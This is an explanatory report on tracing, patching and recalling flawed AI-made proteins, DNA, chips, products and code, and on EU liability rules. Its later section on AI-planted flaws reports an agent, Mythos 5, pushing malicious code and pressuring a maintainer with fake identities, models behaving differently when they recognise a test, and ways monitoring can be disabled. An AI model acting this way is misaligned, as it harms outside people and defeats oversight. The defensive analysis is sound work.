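In September 2026, Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's *SynthID Bio*, a family of watermarks for biology. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports that in laboratory tests, marked proteins designed to attach to three targets did as well as unmarked ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *生物安全领域里程碑*, reports that the tests compared how many designs worked, how tightly they attached and how varied their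 sequences were.

SynthID Bio also has a version for protein shapes, which changes a small part of the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts those shapes. The predictions therefore carry the mark no matter who runs the model, which the standard text watermark can't ensure. But Chen, Guo and colleagues point out that SynthID Bio can't store a user's ID number and that there is no evidence it withstands deliberate attacks. Experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* also warn that AI tools can remove the marks.

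### From DNA to protein

Some models write DNA instead of proteins. DNA has four letters, and a cell reads them in groups of three, called codons. Each codon stands for one amino acid, but most amino acids have several codons. CAT and CAC, for example, both stand for histidine.

*Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two watermarks. One of them, DNAMark, influences only the third letter of a codon, and only where the choice leaves the amino acid the same, so it can't affect the protein or be detected in it.

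CentralMark influences the second letter of each codon, which largely determines the amino acid. Codons with T in the middle, for instance, stand for five amino acids that have no other codons. Favoring certain middle letters therefore favors certain amino acids, and a detector can find that preference in the protein without seeing the DNA.

The table shows the share of marked sequences that the detector found when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. The last two columns show the results after random changes at a rate of 5%.

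| Watermark | Unchanged | Letters replaced | Codons added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text watermark, adapted to DNA | 76.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| DNAMark | 84.5% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| CentralMark, read from the DNA | 87.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| CentralMark, read from the protein | 86.8% | 82.5% | 75.9% |

CentralMark thus loses almost nothing when DNA is translated into protein. A 5% mutation rate is also a harsh test, since Zhang and colleagues put natural rates at one in 1,000 or lower. The new marks hold up better than the standard one because they are based on a biological AI model's representation of what the sequence does, which small mutations hardly change.

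Even so, the detector missed at least one in eight marked sequences before any mutation. DNA has only four letters, so each choice of letter provides little evidence of a mark, and a stronger mark can make the model repeat itself or produce nonsense. CentralMark also changes the protein, and Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested any marked protein in a laboratory. Their main evidence that marked proteins still work is a computer prediction that a marked gene-editing protein would fold roughly like the natural one.

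### What a biological mark is good for

The obvious use of a mark in a designed protein is to trace a harmful protein to its designer. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach elegant but limited. Altering the protein can damage the mark. Many design tools are also open-source and don't ask users who they are, and someone who plans to do harm can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

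A more realistic use is to help identify harmless orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests adding SynthID Bio to design tools that already have safeguards against misuse. A DNA supplier that finds the mark would have some assurance that the order is safe, while unmarked orders would go through the usual checks. Missing a mark would only delay a legitimate customer. A false match is worse, so the mark should supplement the usual screening, not replace it.

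DNA suppliers' own records are probably more useful for tracing. Brackmann and colleagues note that these suppliers already store the sequences they make, and that almost anyone who wants to produce a designed protein has to order either the protein or its DNA. The records also cover unmarked designs, and an investigator can match a mutated sample to a stored sequence by similarity. They are like an AI provider's log of generated code, but they include designs from every model.

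### The update to DNA screening

Many DNA suppliers also screen orders before making them. Their software compares each order with known sequences of concern, such as genes for toxins. A protein redesigned by AI may do the same job with a very different sequence, so the software may not recognise it.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers worked with suppliers and screening companies to test whether screening programs could recognise proteins redesigned by AI, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Working entirely on computers, they used AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but much less reliable on the redesigned ones, and one flagged only 23% of them.

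The team treated the gap like a software vulnerability and told the companies and governments privately, so that the developers could update their programs before the team published its findings. The updated programs flagged 72% of the redesigned sequences on average, and 97% of those most likely to work like the original.

The companies patched the software that screens DNA orders, so nobody had to change or withdraw any designs. The patch applies to any design ordered through that software, whichever model produced it and however often people have copied the file. A few suppliers and software developers can also update much faster than thousands of laboratories. The patch doesn't affect DNA already shipped, though a supplier with good records could run the new software on its past orders and contact the customers concerned.

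The detection rates don't directly measure how much harm screening prevents. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some of these redesigned proteins, so many of the missed sequences might do nothing. But the 97% applies to the design tools of that time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will limit access to the worst agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken it.

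The next update may have to be larger. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a protein would do instead of what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Brackmann and colleagues suggest that software could also compare predicted protein shapes, though perhaps only for orders that resemble nothing known, because the method is slow and expensive. The companies have continued to collaborate, and *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has authors from two DNA suppliers and several developers of screening software.

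### Organisms that stop without permission

Researchers have used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and to help design altered microbes. If such an organism spreads outside the laboratory, nobody can collect every copy. Its makers can only limit its spread in advance, which biologists call biocontainment.

There are two main methods for stopping an engineered cell. A kill switch, which resembles revocation in software, is a set of genes that kills the cell when a certain signal appears or disappears. The other method makes the cell depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, so the cell stops when nobody renews the supply, like a program whose permit has expired.

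Both methods can fail through mutation. A cell that loses its kill switch survives when the others die, and its descendants replace them. US guidelines for research with altered microbes have long used a limit of one escaping cell in 100 million. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells, so at that rate about 10,000 of them would escape.

Dependence on an artificial nutrient has worked much better. In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* (2015), Rovner, Isaacs and colleagues rewrote three essential genes of the bacterium *E. coli* so that each needed an amino acid not found in nature. They found no escaped cells among about 100 billion. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, the true escape rate is probably below three in 100 billion. That could still mean up to 30 escaped cells in a litre of culture, and up to 300,000 in a 10,000-litre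 industrial tank.

An escaped cell can also multiply. If it doubled every hour, it would have about 17 million descendants after a day. Most laboratory strains compete poorly in the wild, so many escapes would die out, but a cell that survived could spread widely even if few had escaped. Combining independent safeguards helps a great deal. If two safeguards each fail in one cell per 100 million, both would fail in only one per 10 quadrillion. They would fail together more often if one mutation could disable both.

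Nutrient dependence doesn't work for every organism. A virus has no metabolism of its own, so its makers have to limit which cells it can infect instead. Anyone who has the genome sequence can also make a version without the safeguard, just as anyone can remove an expiry check from open-source code.

Tracing organisms is an older idea. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Jupiter, Ficht and colleagues (2010) proposed in *DNA Watermarking of Infectious Agents* that each laboratory working with dangerous microbes should use strains with its own confidential DNA tag. If a microbe got out, investigators could read the tag to identify the likely source. Jupiter and colleagues acknowledged that the tags would not help trace natural strains or existing stocks, and that it would be hard to show that a tag has no effect on the organism. The same limits would apply to a tag in an AI-designed genome.

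### Chips

A chip's circuits can't be changed after manufacture, but many chips also run their own software. This includes firmware, which is stored in a device and controls its hardware, and microcode, a layer inside a processor that breaks complex instructions into simpler steps. Makers can send users new versions of both, much as they do with other software.

Such updates can change how a chip uses its circuits, but not the circuits themselves. The record of ordinary processors shows roughly how far they go:

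- **Switching a part off.** In 2014 Intel found a fault in a feature of its Haswell processors that helps programs share memory. A microcode update disabled the feature, so the chips became reliable but lost something that customers had paid for.
- **Preventing further damage.** In 2024 Intel found that some desktop processors were requesting too high a voltage and wearing out. New microcode corrected the voltage but could not repair damaged chips, so Intel extended its warranty and replaced them.
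- **No repair at all.** In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the first code that iPhones run when they start, in models from the 4S to the X. Apple had stored this code in read-only memory, so it could not patch phones already sold.

Google and other companies already use AI to lay out chips, and flaws in these designs should fall into the same groups. If a poor layout makes some signals arrive late, firmware may be able to run the chip more slowly. If a calculating unit gives wrong answers, software can avoid it, provided the chip has another way to do the calculation. A fault in circuits that every operation uses requires a new chip. The maker has to correct the design and manufacture it again, which usually takes months, and then replace the chips already in use.

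In 1994 Intel offered to replace its Pentium processors because of a mistake in a table used for division, and set aside $475 million for the cost. An AI-designed chip with a similar mistake would be no cheaper to replace. Makers can reduce the harm from mistakes found later by including microcode, spare circuits or off switches in the design, although each takes up space and needs protection against misuse.

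Finding faulty chips is easier than finding copies of faulty code, because chips come from few factories and makers record batch numbers. Batch numbers don't show whether an AI tool designed the faulty circuit, so the maker also has to keep records of its design process.

### Vehicles and consumer goods

When a maker can't repair a product through software, it has to persuade owners to act. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get repaired, even though the repair is free and the regulator requires makers to write to registered owners.

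Recalls of consumer goods do much worse. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that recalls had corrected about 65% of affected products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall figure is higher because it includes stock in warehouses and shops. When makers could contact buyers directly, about half of the products were corrected.

An over-the-air update needs no trip to the workshop, so it can reach most connected cars within weeks. A typical workshop recall of a million cars would leave about 250,000 unrepaired, while an update would miss mainly cars that are out of use or out of contact. But an update can repair only faults that software controls. When some Chevrolet Bolt batteries caught fire, General Motors first used software to limit charging to 90%, but later had to replace batteries.

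A product may also remain defective after a recall update is installed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an over-the-air update as the remedy. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after identifying 20 crashes of cars that had received it.

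Remote control can make a physical recall more complete. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because batteries were catching fire. It sent updates that first limited charging and then blocked it, and phone networks warned owners directly. By January 2017 customers had returned about 96% of roughly three million phones. Few manufacturers can contact every owner of a product and switch off every copy.

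If people download an AI-designed machine part and print it themselves, the printed parts are likely to have no serial numbers, and the designer may not know who made them. A website that shares such files could at least keep a list of who downloaded each one and write to them if the part turns out to be weak.

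## Do these measures work against flaws planted to stay hidden?

Most flaws are accidental, and the more people use a program, the more likely these flaws are to show. A planted flaw is deliberate and designed to go unnoticed. It can stay inactive through the trial, the rollout and months of ordinary use, and then act in every copy at once.

Post-release measures are much weaker against such flaws. Staged rollouts rarely reveal them, short cooldowns end too soon to catch them, and a valid signature gives little assurance that code is free of them. Luck played a large part in the discovery of the two best-known cases. Records of who wrote what are more valuable here, because one planted flaw is a reason to distrust everything else by the same author. There is little evidence so far that AI models plant hidden flaws in ordinary work, though in a 2026 test one model tried to get malicious code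 into a real project.

### Why a clean trial proves nothing

Suppose a maker thinks there is a 1% chance that a new version has a serious accidental fault, which would strike one use in 10,000. A trial of 30,000 uses would reveal such a fault about 95% of the time. If the trial is clean, the chance that the fault exists falls from 1% to about 0.05%:

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005

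Now suppose the 1% is the chance that somebody planted a flaw that does nothing before January 1. A trial in November will be clean whether or not the flaw exists, so the calculation becomes:

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

The maker has learned nothing about the flaw, and would still learn nothing from a trial of 30 million uses. If the program has 10,000 users by January 1, the flaw acts on all their machines that day, before the maker can patch most of them.

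Testers can set a machine's clock forward to look for flaws that activate on a later date. But a planted flaw may respond to something other than a date, such as a message that only the attacker knows, and nobody can test every possible trigger.

Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because somebody may find the flaw by reading the code or noticing a side effect, or a newer scanner may detect it. In the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, ordinary vulnerabilities had about a 22% chance of being fixed in any given year. The chance is probably lower for a carefully hidden flaw.

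### xz: five weeks

Most versions of Linux include xz, a compression tool. In 2024 one of its maintainers, who had spent about two years earning that position, added a backdoor that could let an attacker into servers through their remote login program. The first version with the backdoor came out in late February and the second on March 9, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

Freund, a database developer, revealed the xz backdoor on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first release that contained it (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund had noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because one step in the backdoor was slow. A memory-checking tool had also reported errors.

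Slow adoption helped most against the xz backdoor. Stable versions of Linux take months to include new software, and Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, wrote that the affected versions were mostly pre-release. A cooldown of three to seven days would have been too short, because the backdoor went undiscovered for weeks. Code review and signing also failed, because the attacker was a maintainer and had the signing key.

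The discovery was mostly luck, because Freund might have had no reason to investigate if the backdoor had run faster. Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions of Linux, had a major release due four weeks later and delayed its beta to rebuild its packages.

### SolarWinds: almost nine months

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, inserted a backdoor into Orion's updates while SolarWinds was building them. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its own certificate, and up to 18,000 customers installed them from March onwards.

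The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. The attackers then broke further into only a small fraction of the affected networks, so most customers saw no sign of trouble. The US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May, but neither its investigators nor SolarWinds identified the cause. In December the security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network. Its staff had become suspicious when somebody registered a new phone for an employee's account.

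The signature gave customers false assurance, and a customer who waited a month before updating still got the backdoor. Investigators found it, but only after almost nine months, and partly by luck, because the attackers had broken into a company that investigates break-ins. FireEye and Microsoft then used a kind of revocation, taking over an internet address that the backdoor contacted and using it to switch off many copies. This didn't remove attackers who had already set up other ways in.

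### TanStack: valid provenance, malicious code

TanStack is a family of popular JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The malware stole passwords and access keys and spread to more than 170 packages.

The malicious versions carried valid signed build attestations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind that standard, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's real release process and used its signing identity. The attestations named the right repository, build service and release process, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing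 wrong.

Some reports, including one by Kurmi (2026) of the security company StepSecurity, described the attestations as level 3, the highest. The SLSA project disagrees, because level 3 requires builds to be kept separate and the build service didn't do that. It says a service that did would have blocked this attack.

Outside monitoring caught the attack. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher detected it in 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, and npm removed them that evening, so waiting a day before installing new versions would have been enough to avoid them. Kurmi credits StepSecurity's automated scanner with the detection. SLSA adds that the release runs that published the malware had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes.

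Discovery depended less on luck than in the other two cases, because several companies constantly scan npm for malware. But the response was too slow for some users. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a breach of the company's GitHub environment, although the attackers didn't reach customers' production systems.

This malware began stealing as soon as someone installed it, which gave scanners something to find. If an attacker had used the same route to plant a flaw with no immediate effect, the flaw might have stayed hidden much longer.

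### Code that arrives after the review

Some packages fetch more code from elsewhere when they run, which is called a deferred dependency. Whoever controls the other source can change that code after the review, so even a careful reviewer may find nothing harmful. An SBOM made at release won't list the later code either.

AI agents have made this problem more common. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed. A user approves a skill once, and it may then download code and open network connections without further approval. The main marketplaces don't require a security review. One malicious campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

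The general remedy is to run only what somebody has reviewed. A user can store a hash of every file at review, block any file that doesn't match, and treat each change as a new release. This also delays legitimate fixes, because they need a review too.

### Would an AI model plant a flaw?

A model might plant flaws because training gave it goals that its developer didn't intend, or because somebody tampered with its training data. Anthropic's risk reports consider a case where a model working inside the company adds backdoors that people would struggle to notice but later models could easily exploit.

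Anthropic's ratings of the overall risk from misaligned models have risen during 2026. The ratings cover several kinds of sabotage and reflect the danger of very serious harm, not the number of flaws.

| Report | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| February, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April, on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August, on several models including Mythos 5 | Low |

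Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives several reasons to think backdoors are unlikely. Mythos Preview didn't plant any when Anthropic gave it tempting opportunities in tests. If it did add a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get around an obstacle in another task. Planting backdoors that made a real difference would also take great skill or many attempts, and Anthropic thinks catching a small share of those attempts would be enough to prevent serious harm.

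That last argument depends on the number of attempts. If Anthropic has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50, but only a 5% chance if the model tries once. The xz attacker needed only one backdoor. The argument is therefore weaker against a model that can wait for a single good opportunity, though Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still struggled to act so subtly.

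Anthropic also acknowledges that a model could in principle act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. If a model did act this way, months of good behaviour would be weak evidence, like the clean trial in November.

The August rating rose mainly because of a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating as a precaution. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure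 its maintainer, who refused the code.

Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. That share is weak evidence about ordinary programming, because AISI had set the agents a hacking task, turned off safeguards and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete without going beyond what was allowed. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

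The agent often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulated environments to see how much this reasoning mattered. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is because training improved or because the models recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

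Tests closer to everyday coding have been more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of research. The four included Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking Anthropic's assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice hidden misbehaviour, because only a later review revealed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

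Deliberate tampering is a separate danger. In April Anthropic wrote that it could not definitively rule out attacks on its training data. In August it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

### Re-examining everything a suspect model wrote

Developers can often search for an accidental mistake by its pattern, but when a model has clearly planted one flaw, the next may look nothing like it. The best remaining clue is who wrote the code. On the day of Freund's message about xz, Delalande (2024) hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

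This reasoning is even stronger for an AI model because all its copies have the same weights. If one copy planted a flaw in a company's login code, another copy given similar work elsewhere may have done the same.

Suppose a company has accepted 10,000 changes to its code. Its records show that the suspect model wrote 400 of them, and that 60 of those affect logins, payments or encryption. Without the records, the company would not know which changes to check first, and checking all of them would take 20,000 hours at two hours each. Checking only the suspect model's changes would take 800 hours, and checking the 60 riskiest would take 120, which three people could finish in a week.

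*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar search by Anthropic of its own logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth case among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and no other case of similar severity turned up.

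A developer can search an enormous number of records if it has kept them, but a subtle flaw in code is harder to recognise than a break-in in a transcript. If a Claude model is suspected of planting the flaw, a company should also want reviewers other than Claude.

### Missing records and mass replacement

Even a small gap in the records matters. If a suspect model planted ten flaws at random among its changes, and the records cover 90% of those changes, the chance that they cover all ten flaws is only 35%. The chance is lower if the model works more often where nobody keeps records, or is more likely to plant flaws there.

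The post on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on one of Anthropic's clusters. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the agent was outside the monitoring system.

In another case, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months without blocking filters for biological weapons, and the same setting stopped it from logging the filters' warnings. Because it had kept the transcripts, it could check them later, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. A company that keeps the code and the conversation that produced it can likewise re-examine them if it loses trust in the original checks.

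Even complete records can identify more code than anyone can replace. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If Anthropic lost trust in the model that wrote this code, withdrawing all of it could remove much of the company's software. Someone trustworthy would have to write the replacement code, which would introduce new mistakes.

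Debian's response to the xz backdoor was also a compromise. It went back to version 5.4.5, which the attacker had released before adding the backdoor, so for a time it kept using code from someone it knew to be malicious. Most companies will find records of authorship more useful for deciding what to re-examine first than for withdrawing everything. They could withdraw only the parts that are most dangerous and that they can't check quickly.

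### Logs that the author can't change

An author who plants flaws may also falsify the records. The xz attacker had the project's signing key and could have altered even older releases on its website, so Liguori (2024) warned against trusting them. An AI agent with enough access to a repository can delete the notes that name it or change them to name another model.

An independent log takes the record out of the author's hands:

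1. When a model writes a change, the service that runs the model sends the log a hash of the change and the model's version. The agent itself has no access to the log.
2. The log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single short fingerprint.
3. Other organisations regularly save the latest fingerprint.
4. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the log no longer matches the saved fingerprints.

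Because the log arranges the hashes in a tree, anyone can check a single entry without downloading the rest. In a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. Web browsers use such logs to help expose certificates issued to impostors, and Sigstore's public log works similarly.

A log can prove that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. TanStack's attestations would have passed a check for altered entries. Entries can also be missing, so a company would need to reject any change that has no entry. It would also need to prevent agents from turning the logging off. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that there are simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, according to the same blog post.

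### Reproducible builds

Attackers can also add code while the source is being turned into the finished program, as they did at SolarWinds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, with the same tools and settings, gets exactly the same file. Developers have to remove anything that varies, such as the time of the build, which many tools write into the file. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes. A mismatch may mean somebody tampered with one of the builds.

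The SolarWinds attackers left the stored source code unchanged, so comparing a clean rebuild with the signed update would have revealed a difference months before FireEye found the backdoor. But Orion's source code is private, so only SolarWinds, or someone it gave access to, could have done the rebuild. According to SLSA, independent rebuilds would also have exposed an attack like the one on TanStack, because they don't share the original build's contaminated files.

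The code that activated the xz backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository. A build from the release files would therefore have reproduced the backdoor exactly, while a build from the repository would have left it inactive.

None of this exposes a flaw in the source code itself, which is where an AI model that writes code could most easily put one. Every rebuild would contain the flaw, and all the hashes would match. Reproducible builds are still useful when a model comes under suspicion, because they show that the program users run was built from the source code under review. Without them, a company could clear all 400 of the suspect model's changes and still not know what is in the finished program.

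## Who must monitor, fix or recall, and who is liable?

Monitoring, patching and recalling a product cost its maker money, while most of the harm from a flaw falls on users and other people. Makers therefore tend to do less of this work than would be best for society as a whole.

EU law gives most of these duties to the company that sells the product, even if an AI model wrote the code. The United States has no general equivalent, though its regulators can order recalls of vehicles and medical devices. Neither system clearly makes the company behind a coding model responsible for flaws in code the model writes.

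### Why makers do too little

Suppose a program has a 10% chance each year of causing €2 million of harm, and monitoring would prevent half of that harm at a cost of €40,000 a year. Monitoring then saves €100,000 a year on average, well above its cost. But if the maker bears only 5% of the harm, through lost customers, monitoring saves it only €5,000 a year. The maker gains from monitoring only if it bears more than 40% of the harm.

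Customers could reward careful makers by paying more, but they often can't tell which makers are careful. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software, identifies this lack of information as one of two main problems. The other is that vulnerabilities are widespread and makers provide too few updates to fix them.

AI-written code makes the problem worse because it usually has no outside maintainer. If an agent writes nearly the same flawed function for 1,000 companies, each would have to pay to find the flaw in its own copy, and none would have a reason to warn the others.

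### Dates in EU law

Three EU laws matter most here. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the new Product Liability Directive, determines who must compensate people for harm from defective products.

| From | Duty | Law |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act |
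| December 9, 2026 | Compensate people harmed by defective software newly placed on the market | Product Liability Directive |
| December 2, 2027 | Monitor stand-alone high-risk AI systems, report serious incidents and correct faults | AI Act |
| December 11, 2027 | Provide security updates, keep an SBOM, and correct, withdraw or recall unsafe products | Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Meet the same AI Act duties for high-risk AI built into other products | AI Act |

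### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act puts its main duties on the manufacturer, normally the company that markets the product under its own name. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on the same duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties are now in force. They also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

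- Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours, it describes the flaw and the attack in general terms, along with any steps users can take.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These deadlines start only when it learns of an attack, so they do not shorten the years a flaw may go unnoticed before then.

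From December 2027, the European Union will also require manufacturers to test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates must be free and, where suitable, install automatically unless the user opts out. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a product doesn't meet the security requirements must immediately correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

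Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. But about 30% of vulnerabilities would still be present after five years, given the average lifetime of 1,501 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues found (e^(−1825/1501) ≈ 0.30). Products that people keep for longer should get longer support, but the manufacturer makes the first estimate of how long people will keep them.

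The SBOM duty is also weaker than CISA's recommendations. Manufacturers need to list only the components that the product uses directly, and they can choose not to show the list to customers. So a hospital might still be unable to search its suppliers' SBOMs for a flawed component.

Some AI-written software falls outside the Act. It doesn't cover programs that a company writes only for its own use, or most websites and cloud services that aren't part of another product. Many apps built with tools such as Lovable probably fall under the second exclusion. Larger cloud providers have duties under a separate EU law, but the owner of a small web app may not.

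### Open-source software

A volunteer who publishes free code without trying to make money from it has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. But a company that builds the code into a commercial product must check the code, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainer, and fix the flaw in its own product. If the company writes a fix, it must share the fix with the maintainer.

Companies that use open-source code will have to repair their products even if the maintainer is too busy to fix the code. This could help with the thousands of flaws that AI models have found in open-source projects, but it doesn't help with code that an agent wrote from scratch.

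Foundations and companies that give open-source projects sustained support have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and report exploited vulnerabilities in projects they help to develop, but authorities can't fine them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, source code licensed commercially is covered, but code shared publicly without commercial intent generally is not.

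### The AI Act

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help control critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must collect data on how the systems perform in use. Providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died and two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. If a system breaks the rules, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

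These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply.

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, not to ordinary programs that AI wrote. They don't cover a billing program that contains no AI, even if a model wrote every line. The Act's duty to mark AI-generated text doesn't cover source code either.

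### Who pays compensation

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.

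According to the opening explanatory paragraphs (recitals) of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even if people use it through the cloud, and so is a design file that controls a machine. A company that sells an AI-designed file for a 3D-printed bracket can therefore be liable if a defect in the design causes the bracket to break and injure someone.

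Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps that control as long as it can still send updates. On its own, this rule might encourage manufacturers to give up the ability to update their products, but the Cyber Resilience Act largely removes that incentive by requiring updates.

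Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a product the manufacturer still controls, this includes knowledge gained after release. As AI models get better at finding flaws, courts may become less willing to accept that a flaw was undiscoverable. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that most of the countries they looked at are keeping this defence, but Finland's draft law leaves it out.

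The main weakness of the European Union's liability rules is that they leave out some of the most common harms from insecure code. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal files. Companies can't claim for their own losses, and the rules don't cover leaked data or purely financial losses. Other laws may cover these harms.

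The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and these are due by December 9, 2026. By August 17, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs, and eight other countries had published bills.

### A small firm's heating controller

Suppose a firm with 12 employees starts selling a home heating controller in the EU in March 2028. A coding model wrote most of the controller's software, including an access check that lets everyone in when the list of approved users is empty. In January 2029, the firm learns that attackers are using this flaw to switch off boilers. Pipes freeze and burst in several homes and a hotel.

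The firm is the manufacturer, so it can't pass its duties on to the model. It should already have assessed the product's security risks, checked its components and declared that it meets the requirements. Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* argues that the Act allows AI-written code, but that a firm is unlikely to comply if nobody reviews the code or the outside libraries the model adds.

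Once it knows of the attacks, the firm must act:

1. It sends the early warning within 24 hours. As a small firm, it can't be fined for missing this first deadline.
2. It sends the fuller report within 72 hours, and tells customers how to protect themselves. Adding one approved user would work here, because the list would no longer be empty.
3. It releases a free fix without delay. If it can't make the controller safe, it has to withdraw or recall it.
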